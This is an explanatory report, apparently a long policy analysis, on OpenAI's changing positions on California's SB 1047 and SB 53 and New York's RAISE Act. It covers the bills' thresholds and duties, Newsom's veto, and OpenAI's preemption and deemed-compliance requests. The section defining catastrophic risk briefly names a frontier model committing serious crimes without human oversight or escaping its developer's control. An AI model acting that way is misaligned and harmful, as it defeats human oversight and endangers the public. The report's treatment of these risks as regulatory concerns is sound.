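# OpenAI's positions on California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

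## What are SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act?

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, California's first bill on the dangers of advanced AI, in *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a letter to the bill's author. A year later the company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2025), wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. He asked for deemed compliance, which would treat companies that had signed certain federal or European agreements as meeting California's requirements. By July 2026 Lehane (2026) was welcoming the laws of California, New York and Illinois in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. The next month OpenAI wanted California's law to "be amended to expand safeguards", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

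SB 1047 and SB 53 are California Senate bills from 2024 and 2025, and the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a New York law from 2025. All three concern frontier models. The term usually refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, but lawmakers in both states needed a measurable definition and chose the amount of computation used in training. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. It also counts the computation used to modify a model later, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by dividing the training into stages. SB 1047 defined a "computing cluster" as a data center able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second. Such a center would need about twelve days at its full theoretical speed to perform 10^26 operations.

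Computing power is only an indirect measure of danger, but it usually lets a company tell before training starts whether the law will apply. SB 53 requires state officials to consider this when they review the definitions each year.

The legislators were concerned with catastrophes rather than everyday harms such as biased hiring software. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The major AI companies had already begun publishing their own plans for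 such risks, but California's legislature found that not all developers were reporting consistently and fully enough to protect the public. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) cites Congress's failure to pass a comprehensive law on the subject as a reason for the state to act.

The terms are in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047*, which lawmakers passed in 2024, in its successor, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

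| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Senator Scott Wiener | Senator Scott Wiener | Assemblymember Alex Bores, Senator Andrew Gounardes |
| Dates | Proposal February 7, 2024; final passage August 29, 2024 | Signature September 29, 2025 | Passage June 2025; signature December 19, 2025; amendment March 27, 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost, or of costly fine-tuned versions; operators of large computing clusters | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Same thresholds as SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
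| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability, yearly outside audit, incident reports within 72 hours, no release at unreasonable risk | Published framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days, internal-risk summaries, whistleblower protection | SB 53's publications and summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, ownership statements, fees |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; new Board of Frontier Models to approve key rules | Attorney general; reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general; new office in the Department of Financial Services |
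| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat; damages besides | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Fate | Veto on September 29, 2024 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 was the strictest of the three. Before training began, a developer would have needed the ability to shut the model down completely and a written safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. From 2026, each developer would have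 needed an independent audit every year, and its chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. The maximum fine would have risen with the cost of the model's computing. For a model whose computing cost $1 billion, it would have been $100 million for a first violation that did harm and $300 million for a later one.

In California, a bill that passes both houses goes to the governor, who can sign it into law or veto it and return it with written reasons. The legislature then has 60 days to override the veto (California State Assembly daily file, 2024). An override requires 27 votes in the 40-seat Senate (California State Senate, *Governor's Vetoes*, 2024) and a two-thirds vote in the Assembly. The legislature did not override the veto of SB 1047, so the bill died.

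In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticized the bill for ignoring where a system was used, so that a large model would face stringent standards even for basic functions. But he accepted most of the bill's premise. He rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, as long as it was based on evidence.

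His first objection applies to SB 53 about as much as to SB 1047. The law he signed exactly a year later keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, drops the training-cost test and puts its heaviest duties on companies with large revenues, so it also leaves out small models. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. The main difference between the bills is that SB 1047 would have had a state court judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, whereas SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose their practices and follow them.

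### The working group

That change came largely from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a group of experts that Newsom convened. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. In 2025 they published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, whose principle was "trust but verify".

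*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Governments that regulate before they have enough evidence may entrench bad rules, but waiting for it may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. It trusts the companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own safety practices and publish their reasons for them, and it gives public bodies the means to check. Cuéllar, one of the study's co-authors, helped shape the law, so its account is not fully independent. But it agrees with the statute, whose findings cite the working group and refer to building a "transparent evidence environment".

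On July 9, 2025, Wiener amended SB 53 to incorporate the group's recommendations, adding disclosure duties for the largest companies, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, later amendments addressed opponents' concerns by removing independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

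### What SB 53 requires

Under the statute's central duty, every large frontier developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which the company will treat a model as dangerous, the safeguards it will apply, its use of outside assessors, and its security for unreleased model weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model). The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards itself. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days of the change.

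A developer must publish a second document, the transparency report, whenever it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer, large or small, must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outsiders took part. A company can include all this in the "system card" it may already publish with a model. It may redact trade secrets or security-sensitive passages if it explains the kind of redaction and keeps the full text for five years.

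Two kinds of report go to the state and stay confidential. Developers must report a critical safety incident, which can be any of four kinds of serious event, to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the Office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, which may happen long before public release. These summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule by informing the Office in writing.

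The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Its whistleblower protections bar developers from silencing or punishing covered employees who warn the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers of a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, a much smaller group than in SB 1047, which would also have covered other staff and some contractors and unpaid advisers.

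Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer that hid an incident would break the law but not face these penalties. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

### New York's chapter amendment

The RAISE Act reached its final form through a process peculiar to New York. A governor who wants changes to a bill that has already passed can agree to sign it as it stands if the legislature agrees to pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that amends it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's, and Bores, its sponsor, negotiated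 a version that adopted much of California's wording but kept several of New York's own provisions.

Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on December 19, 2025. The New York State Senate's version of the amendment, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), followed on January 8, 2026, and she signed the amendment on March 27. It replaced the original text with an article that copies SB 53's definitions and disclosure duties almost word for word. The original had carried penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

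Most of the remaining differences make New York's law stricter. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. The new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to the schedule for internal-risk summaries, and it can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them, renew it every two years and pay toward the cost of running the system. However, the amended RAISE Act has no counterpart to SB 53's whistleblower chapter.

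The third section of the amended RAISE Act changes its start date from the ninetieth day after the bill became law to January 1, 2027. The law firm Wiley gives the same date in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), as does Davis Wright Tremaine in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *From Transparency to Oversight*, a law firm's note on JD Supra, instead gives July 1, 2027.

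### CAISI, the EU Code and preemption

OpenAI's proposals to the states rely on two sets of rules from elsewhere. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is a federal center that tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In his veto message, Newsom cited the institute's guidance on national security risks as an example of evidence-based policy.

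The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice is a voluntary code that makers of general-purpose AI can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's AI law. The trade publication CIO Dive reports that OpenAI signed it. In a 2025 letter quoted by PYMNTS, Lehane described the code's requirements as "similar to many being contemplated in California".

SB 53 also has a deemed compliance rule, but it covers only incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer that declares its intent to follow the designated standard then counts as meeting the state's reporting duty. The amended RAISE Act has a similar rule, but New York's office must receive copies of the federal reports.

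Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). By March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the White House was urging Congress to preempt such laws outright. Under one section of SB 53, the law does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The same section bars California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

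## Why did OpenAI oppose SB 1047 in 2024?

OpenAI's main objection to SB 1047 was that the federal government, rather than a state, should regulate frontier models. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, made this argument in a letter to Senator Wiener dated August 21, 2024, and marked "OPPOSE". He copied Governor Newsom and the members of the Assembly, and the company emailed the letter to the press, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

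OpenAI came out against SB 1047 after Wiener had already softened it, a week before the bill's final vote in the Assembly. The legislative tracker FastDemocracy lists a committee's approval on August 15, changes to the text on August 19 and 22, and passage by 48 votes to 16 on August 28. The committee's changes were considerable, as Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor of the bill. Wiener gave up a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and moved its most important tasks to the state's existing Government Operations Agency. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophe, instead of providing "reasonable assurance". The changes also limited civil penalties to violations that did harm or created an imminent threat. Kwon seems to have had the revised text in mind, since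 he complained of the attorney general and the Board of Frontier Models and never mentioned the abandoned division.

### National security

Kwon began with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. He thought these risks were best managed by federal bodies, namely the White House's science office, the Commerce Department with its AI Safety Institute, the National Security Council, and the defense and intelligence agencies. He wrote that they had the knowledge to handle a crisis and could deal with its international aspects. He added that the balance between open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed ones involves export controls and investment rules, which are also federal responsibilities.

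Almost all of Kwon's argument about weapons concerns who enforces the rules. It would not have counted against a federal law that copied SB 1047's duties word for word and put the Commerce Department in charge of them, but it would have counted against nearly any state law on the subject, however light. He could have used the same material to criticize the provisions themselves, but did not. Under SB 1047, a California court might have had to decide whether a company took reasonable care to keep its model from helping someone make a nerve agent, and the court might have disagreed with federal weapons experts.

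The final text that the California Legislature passed addressed part of the worry. Developers had to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and its parent agency, and the state's own guidance had to be consistent with theirs. A developer did not have to follow the bill's safety duties where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract, and the whole chapter gave way to any federal law that preempted it. Wiener would have welcomed a strong federal law that preempted the bill, according to Kohler (2024) in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary. The argument also leaves out that SB 1047 partly covered criminal conduct, which states routinely deal with. One of the bill's critical harms was mass casualties or heavy damage from a model that, with little human oversight, did something California's Penal Code would treat as a serious crime if a person did it.

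Kwon also argued that if states competed with Washington for "scarce talent and resources", they would dilute agencies' limited expertise and make policy more fragmented and less effective. He gave no estimate of how many people California would have hired. Under the bill, developers would have tested their own models and paid their own auditors. The state's board would have had nine members, with one seat each for experts in weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The attorney general would also have needed specialists, and the audits would have drawn on the same small pool of experts. Kwon's argument therefore has some merit, but a federal audit requirement would have created much the same demand.

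### Patchwork and federal action

Kwon wrote that federal policy would "foster innovation" and that a patchwork of state laws would not. In August 2024, states had few laws in this field. In *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*, Brice (2024) reported for Fortune that SB 1047 would have been the first US law to make developers of large models test them for safety. Colorado had passed a law on discrimination by AI systems, and Utah had passed one on telling consumers when they were dealing with AI. Kwon did not name a rule in any other state that would have conflicted with Wiener's bill.

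Kwon's worry makes more sense as a prediction. More than a dozen states have passed comprehensive privacy laws since 2018, as Kohler notes, and states could have done the same for AI safety. Senator Scott Wiener replied that, by OpenAI's reasoning, California would never have passed its privacy law, and Californians would have had no protection for their data because Congress had not acted. Kwon compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which he described as mainly federal matters. The internet is an imperfect example. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by Wiener's office, Wiener cited net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, as a subject on which California had led.

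Kwon also argued that the federal government was already acting on AI. He pointed to the voluntary safety commitments that the White House had obtained from leading labs, including OpenAI, in July 2023, and to President Biden's executive order on AI that October. He also wrote that members of Congress had introduced a series of bills to regulate frontier models. OpenAI had announced its support for three bills, which would give the AI Safety Institute congressional backing, widen access to AI research resources, and fund AI education. As Kwon described them, none of the three would have placed a safety duty on developers.

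So the federal alternative to SB 1047 was mostly promises, with legislation to follow. Wiener agreed that "ideally Congress would handle this" but doubted that it would. Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law when Newsom signed SB 53 a year later.

### Would companies have left California?

Kwon wrote that SB 1047 would slow innovation and "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". To support this, he quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who wrote to Wiener on August 7 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or decline to release models in California.

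Wiener responded the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), rejecting Kwon's argument that the bill would drive companies out of California. He called it a "tired argument" that the technology industry had also made about California's privacy law, and said the predicted departures never happened. He added that the argument made no sense because the bill applied to companies doing business in California, wherever they had their headquarters. The bill's text supports this point, since it defines a developer by the training a company carries out, regardless of where the company is based.

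His reply does not address Lofgren's other warning, that companies might keep their models out of California. She cited Meta, which had recently decided not to release its advanced multimodal models in Europe because of the rules there. Companies could do the same in California, but OpenAI, which is headquartered in San Francisco, would have had to give up the market in its home state.

Kwon did not identify which of the bill's duties would slow innovation, and the claim fits poorly with his support for federal regulation. If tests, audits and a shutdown capability slow research, they would also do so under a federal law. Otherwise, his economic argument rests only on the problem of differing state laws and the risk that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

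### Did OpenAI object to any provision?

Wiener's main reply was that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill", which was right as far as Kwon's own words go. Kwon named the safety and security protocols, enforcement by the attorney general, and the Board of Frontier Models, but each time he objected that a state was handling a national security matter. He didn't object to what a protocol must contain, how large the penalties were, or who would sit on the board. He didn't mention the shutdown capability, the outside audits, the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, the whistleblower rules or the computing threshold.

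Kwon wrote that OpenAI shared the concerns in Lofgren's letter, which also criticized specific provisions of the bill. Lofgren objected that the bill relied on federal guidance that did not yet exist. She argued that nobody would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off at any time, and that companies would stop releasing open models if they were liable for what strangers did with them. (In the final text, the shutdown duty covered only models under the developer's control.) She also thought the bill emphasized hypothetical dangers at the expense of demonstrable ones such as discrimination and misinformation. Kwon quoted only her sentences on the economy and on companies leaving, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI meant to adopt her other criticisms.

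Wiener overstated OpenAI's agreement with SB 1047 when he thanked the company for appearing to acknowledge that the core provisions were "reasonable and implementable". Kwon had supported only "the intent behind some of its provisions", above all the aim that companies should develop and deploy frontier systems safely, and did not say whether the duties were workable.

Anthropic, a rival developer that the bill would also have covered, objected to an earlier draft that would have let the attorney general sue for negligence before any disaster had happened. It proposed changes, and Wiener accepted some of them. Anthropic then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it remained wary of broad enforcement and extensive reporting, Brice reported. In his letter, Kwon thanked Wiener's staff for several months of engagement but requested no amendments.

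He suggested that states could still pass targeted laws on bias in hiring and on deepfakes and help build data centers and power plants, and he said OpenAI was ready to work with them on this. The offer did not narrow the disagreement over SB 1047, because the bill was about catastrophic risk, which he thought the federal government should handle.

### The former employees' letter

The next day, two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders of the technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo of the policy staff, wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) said they had resigned because they had lost trust that OpenAI would develop its systems safely, honestly and responsibly. They were "disappointed but not surprised" that the company was lobbying against the bill.

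Disputing Kwon's arguments, they wrote that the federal measures he had cited did not protect whistleblowers and would not stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They argued that Congress had made clear it did not want to pass meaningful AI regulation, and that if it ever did, its law could preempt California's. They also said that OpenAI had made the same prediction of an exodus about the EU's AI Act, but no exodus followed. They added that the developers had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements in their voluntary commitments.

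Wiener also made this last point. Kwon could reasonably have replied, but did not, that a company can make a voluntary promise without supporting the law. Breaking the promise would embarrass the company, while violating SB 1047 could have led to a fine tied to the computing cost of its model.

Much of the letter was about OpenAI's conduct. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that when they left, the company threatened to take away vested equity worth millions of dollars unless they gave up the right ever to criticize it. They also accused it of deploying GPT-4 prematurely in India, in violation of its own safety procedures, and of claiming to have strict security controls despite a major breach. If these accounts are accurate, they support the parts of SB 1047 that would have protected employees who spoke up and required companies to publish a protocol they could be held to.

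Their charge that OpenAI's complaints did not "seem in good faith" is weaker. It depends largely on the contrast between chief executive Sam Altman's calls for regulation and the company's opposition to an actual bill. But Altman had made his best-known appeal in testimony to Congress, and a company can consistently want federal rules and oppose state ones. They also quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulation", which is harder to reconcile with Kwon's letter.

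An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company strongly disagreed with "the mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047" and referred the reporter to Kwon's letter, according to Business Insider's *Former OpenAI researchers warn of 'catastrophic harm'* (2024). Kwon had written that letter a day before the former researchers wrote theirs, so it did not answer their allegations. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that in September about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting the bill.

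### Newsom's reason for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, as OpenAI had wanted, but not for the reason OpenAI had given. His main objection, that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored how they were used, does not appear in Kwon's letter.

Newsom and OpenAI had some common ground. Newsom worried about curtailing innovation in a state that he said was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He had just signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known dangers of AI, the sort of targeted state law that Kwon had offered to help with. But he disagreed with OpenAI's main argument, because he thought California's role included regulating the "potential national security implications of this technology". He also wanted clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors and did not think the state could wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

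Newsom's complaint that the bill lacked a basis in evidence was closer to Lofgren's position than to Kwon's. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren praised him for the veto and repeated her view that the matter belonged at the federal level, which Newsom had not conceded. His veto message named no company, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI's lobbying influenced him. Wiener called the veto a setback but said he was glad the governor agreed that California had a part to play. He planned to work with Newsom's expert group in the following year's session.

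## What did OpenAI ask of California in August 2025?

OpenAI asked California to count a frontier developer as meeting the state's requirements once it had signed the EU Code of Practice or a similar framework, or had made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Lehane made this request in a letter to Governor Newsom dated August 11, 2025, nine days before the Assembly's appropriations committee heard SB 53.

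Lehane did not mention SB 53 or any other bill, but SB 53 was the obvious target, because it would have imposed the kind of safety requirements that he wanted the state to treat as already met. OpenAI had marked its 2024 letter on SB 1047 "OPPOSE". This time the subject line referred only to recognizing other safety frameworks, and Lehane wrote to the governor instead of Senator Wiener.

### What the wording would have allowed

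Under Lehane's proposal, developers would qualify either "when they sign onto a parallel regulatory framework like the CoP" (the Code of Practice) or when they enter "a safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency.

A company would meet the first test by signing the Code. It could stop following the Code two years later and still count as compliant in California, and the attorney general would have no state requirement left to enforce against it. Adding words such as "for as long as it complies" would have closed this gap. Lehane may have taken for granted that signatories would keep their promises, since he also wrote of ensuring that companies "adhere to" global and federal safety systems. But when OpenAI (2025) published the letter the next day, it again asked California, in the accompanying post, to treat developers as compliant once they had "signed onto" a framework or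 "entered into" a federal agreement.

The federal route was even looser, because Lehane did not say what an agreement had to contain or how long it had to last. A company could apparently have met every state requirement, including those about other dangers, by promising to let an agency test one model for one danger. He also left unclear whether "state requirements" included SB 53's whistleblower protections. If it did, signing a European code would have released a company from those too.

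According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025), the proposal would have made signatories "presumptively compliant". Lehane's wording was stronger, because a state can rebut a presumption with evidence and he suggested no way to do so.

A critic writing on Substack, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, argued that Lehane used the language of harmonization to ask for substitution. Governments harmonize their rules when they align definitions and cut duplicate paperwork while each keeps its own power to enforce. Under substitution, one set of rules replaces the other. The letter's text supports this argument. If anything, the letter asked for more than substitution, which normally still requires a company to comply with the replacement rules.

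OpenAI already met the test when Lehane wrote. He told Newsom that the company had "last week" become the first US AI company to announce that it would sign the Code. OpenAI had announced this a month earlier, in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*. It did so on July 11, becoming the second leading developer to commit, after France's Mistral, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Lehane's sentence may have come from a July draft.

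On August 1 the EU published a first list of signatories that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, according to MLex's *AI Act's code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025). California would therefore have excused most of the leading American developers without requiring anything new of them. Meta is not on the European Commission's list but could have qualified through a federal agreement.

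### The earlier offer to Washington

Lehane had proposed a similar exchange to the federal government on March 13, 2025, in OpenAI's response to the White House's request for ideas for an "AI Action Plan" (Lehane, 2025). Under his "tightly-scoped framework for voluntary partnership", the government would receive "learnings and access", and companies would receive relief from the "781 and counting" AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year.

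The Commerce Department and the White House's AI czar would oversee the arrangement, perhaps by remaking the institute that later became CAISI. Companies of any size could take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". They would deal with the government through a single office, test models in secure federal facilities and receive classified intelligence about threats. The government would also coordinate technical standards for evaluating frontier models and check foreign models for back doors.

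To attract companies, Lehane suggested easier routes to government contracts, strong protection for the information they shared, and "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". He gave the vetoed SB 1047 as an example of such a regulation. In a footnote, he acknowledged that preemption would need an act of Congress.

The submission is inconsistent about how much state law companies would escape. Lehane first wrote of relief from all 781 bills, many of which presumably had nothing to do with frontier models, but later limited preemption to rules on frontier model security. Even under the narrower version, each company could have chosen whether those state rules applied to it, because joining was voluntary and Lehane set no minimum for what a participant had to share or do.

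Insurance Journal (2025) noted that there was no federal AI law, so the proposal would also have left participants without binding American rules on frontier safety. Lehane did not ask Congress for any such rules. Fortune (2025) contrasted the submission with Sam Altman's many earlier calls for regulation. A preference for federal over state rules could explain OpenAI's 2024 letter but not this proposal, in which the federal part had become optional.

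OpenAI had proposed a narrower version in January in *AI in America* (2025), a policy blueprint with a foreword by Lehane. Companies that tested models and exchanged information with the government would receive preemption "in return", but only from state rules on "the types of risks that the same national security agencies would handle". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*, nonetheless called it "a fully optional safe harbor". By August Lehane no longer limited the relief to the risks covered by federal testing, so a federal agreement on national security testing could have satisfied California's requirements on other risks too.

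Google also sought preemption, asking the White House to preempt "a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", TechTarget reported. Oliver Roberts, who teaches law and runs an AI company, defended OpenAI's request in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). He warned that companies could face 50 different sets of safety standards and reporting rules, and that California could set policy for the whole country because the leading developers are based there.

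Roberts's worry about California is reasonable, since one state's voters would be choosing rules for everyone. His evidence of a patchwork is weaker, because the only frontier safety rule he named was SB 1047. His other examples were Colorado's law on "high risk" AI systems and a batch of California laws on particular uses of AI. He also pointed out that Congress would struggle to define AI and to decide which state laws to displace.

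By August, federal relief from state AI laws looked less likely. Republicans in Congress had failed to put a moratorium on those laws into the year's budget bill, and PYMNTS described OpenAI's approach to California as a reversal in strategy caused by that failure. The dates are consistent with this explanation. OpenAI was still offering to cooperate with other authorities in return for relief from state rules, but it was now asking California to grant that relief, which the state could do without Congress.

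The European route was the new element. In March, Lehane had listed state laws "modeled on the European Union's regulation of AI" among the things that gave China an advantage, but in August he offered a code written to help companies comply with that regulation. The EU's rules for general-purpose models had begun to apply on August 2, so OpenAI had to satisfy them anyway and could save the cost of complying with a second set.

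### Could California have judged frontier models?

Lehane's best argument was that CAISI and the Code had the capacity for reviews and testing "that a state simply cannot do", including tests that require sensitive information and national security knowledge. He said states "genuinely interested in safety" should therefore encourage developers to work with the best-equipped agencies. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique, agreed that California should not try to test models against classified biological threats.

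Under the version of SB 53 pending when Lehane wrote, developers would publish their safety protocols and information about their risk assessments, report serious incidents to the attorney general and eventually hire outside auditors, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025). The bill did not require the state to test anything. The state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff, including attorneys, analysts and IT specialists, at an ongoing cost of about $2 million a year. They would mainly have read reports, investigated and sued, which a state can do without access to classified information.

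Lehane touched on a better version of the argument when he said that states should "incentivize" developers to work with federal agencies. CAISI's tests are voluntary, and a state could encourage companies to accept them by easing its own rules for those that do. This might have drawn in a reluctant developer, but the state would have given up all its requirements in return, even though a company can both submit to federal tests and publish a safety protocol under state law. OpenAI had agreed to federal testing without any such incentive.

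### Startups and a "CEQA for AI innovation"

Lehane also asked California to exempt smaller developers from requirements that larger companies were better able to meet, and to spare them a "liability regime" that might push them out of the state. Legislators had already addressed most of these concerns. In July the Assembly's privacy committee proposed limiting SB 53 to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, which the California State Assembly's analysis said was meant to avoid overburdening startups. The bill set civil penalties for violating its own requirements and did not make developers liable for whatever harm a model caused.

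OpenAI's post put the point more bluntly: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." That is a fair reason to exempt startups, but it weakens a large firm's case for its own relief. Together, the two requests would have left very few companies subject to California's rules, because small developers would have been exempt and large ones could have signed a qualifying agreement instead. A year later, when OpenAI wanted a stricter law, it faced criticism based on the same concern about smaller rivals' costs. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted Darren Kimura, the head of the AI company AI Squared, who thought the new rules could protect established developers from competition.

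Lehane warned Newsom against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". CEQA is a 1970 law that requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it. Opponents of a project can go to court if they think the study is inadequate. In its post, OpenAI blamed CEQA for making housing much harder to build in California, and said this happened because people had not understood the law's broader effects.

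CEQA causes delay because a project must wait for an agency's review, and a lawsuit can prolong the wait. Under SB 53, a developer would not have needed permission to train or release a model. The bill also set no standards for the safety protocols that companies had to write. *The Safe Harbor Trap* argues that California's privacy rules are a closer comparison, since they require risk assessments and cybersecurity audits and have not frozen the technology industry.

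The remark about broader effects raises a subtler worry, that a modest law can become burdensome. SB 53 gave some grounds for it, because the pending version let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. But according to the California State Assembly's July analysis, the attorney general could not have extended the definition to less well-resourced developers without new legislation.

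### China and the Space Race

Lehane argued that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey US state laws and would benefit if inconsistent standards burdened their American competitors. In the March submission, he had claimed more cautiously that state laws are easier to enforce against domestic companies than against Chinese ones. He was probably right about that, but his preferred alternative has the same weakness, since no major Chinese developer appears on the European Commission's list of signatories to the Code.

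The argument also depends on the state rules being costly enough to slow American companies down, and Lehane gave no estimate of that cost. His own description of the Code makes a large cost hard to believe. If California's requirements resembled those OpenAI had already accepted in Europe, meeting both should have cost little extra, but if they differed a great deal, signing the Code was a poor substitute for meeting them. Different forms and deadlines would still have caused some duplicate work, which is a good reason to align the two sets of rules but not to waive one.

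Lehane then asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulations had impeded "rapid innovation and transition technology" in California's aerospace and technology industries. (OpenAI's post has "transistor innovation", which is presumably what he meant.) The comparison assumes that the proposed rules would hold the AI industry back, which is the point in dispute. It is also an odd argument for lighter regulation, since the federal government paid for the American side of the Space Race and told its contractors what to build.

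In the January blueprint, OpenAI had cited Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of every car with a flag and limited cars to four miles an hour. Having to publish a safety protocol and report serious incidents is a much lighter burden.

### The "California Approach"

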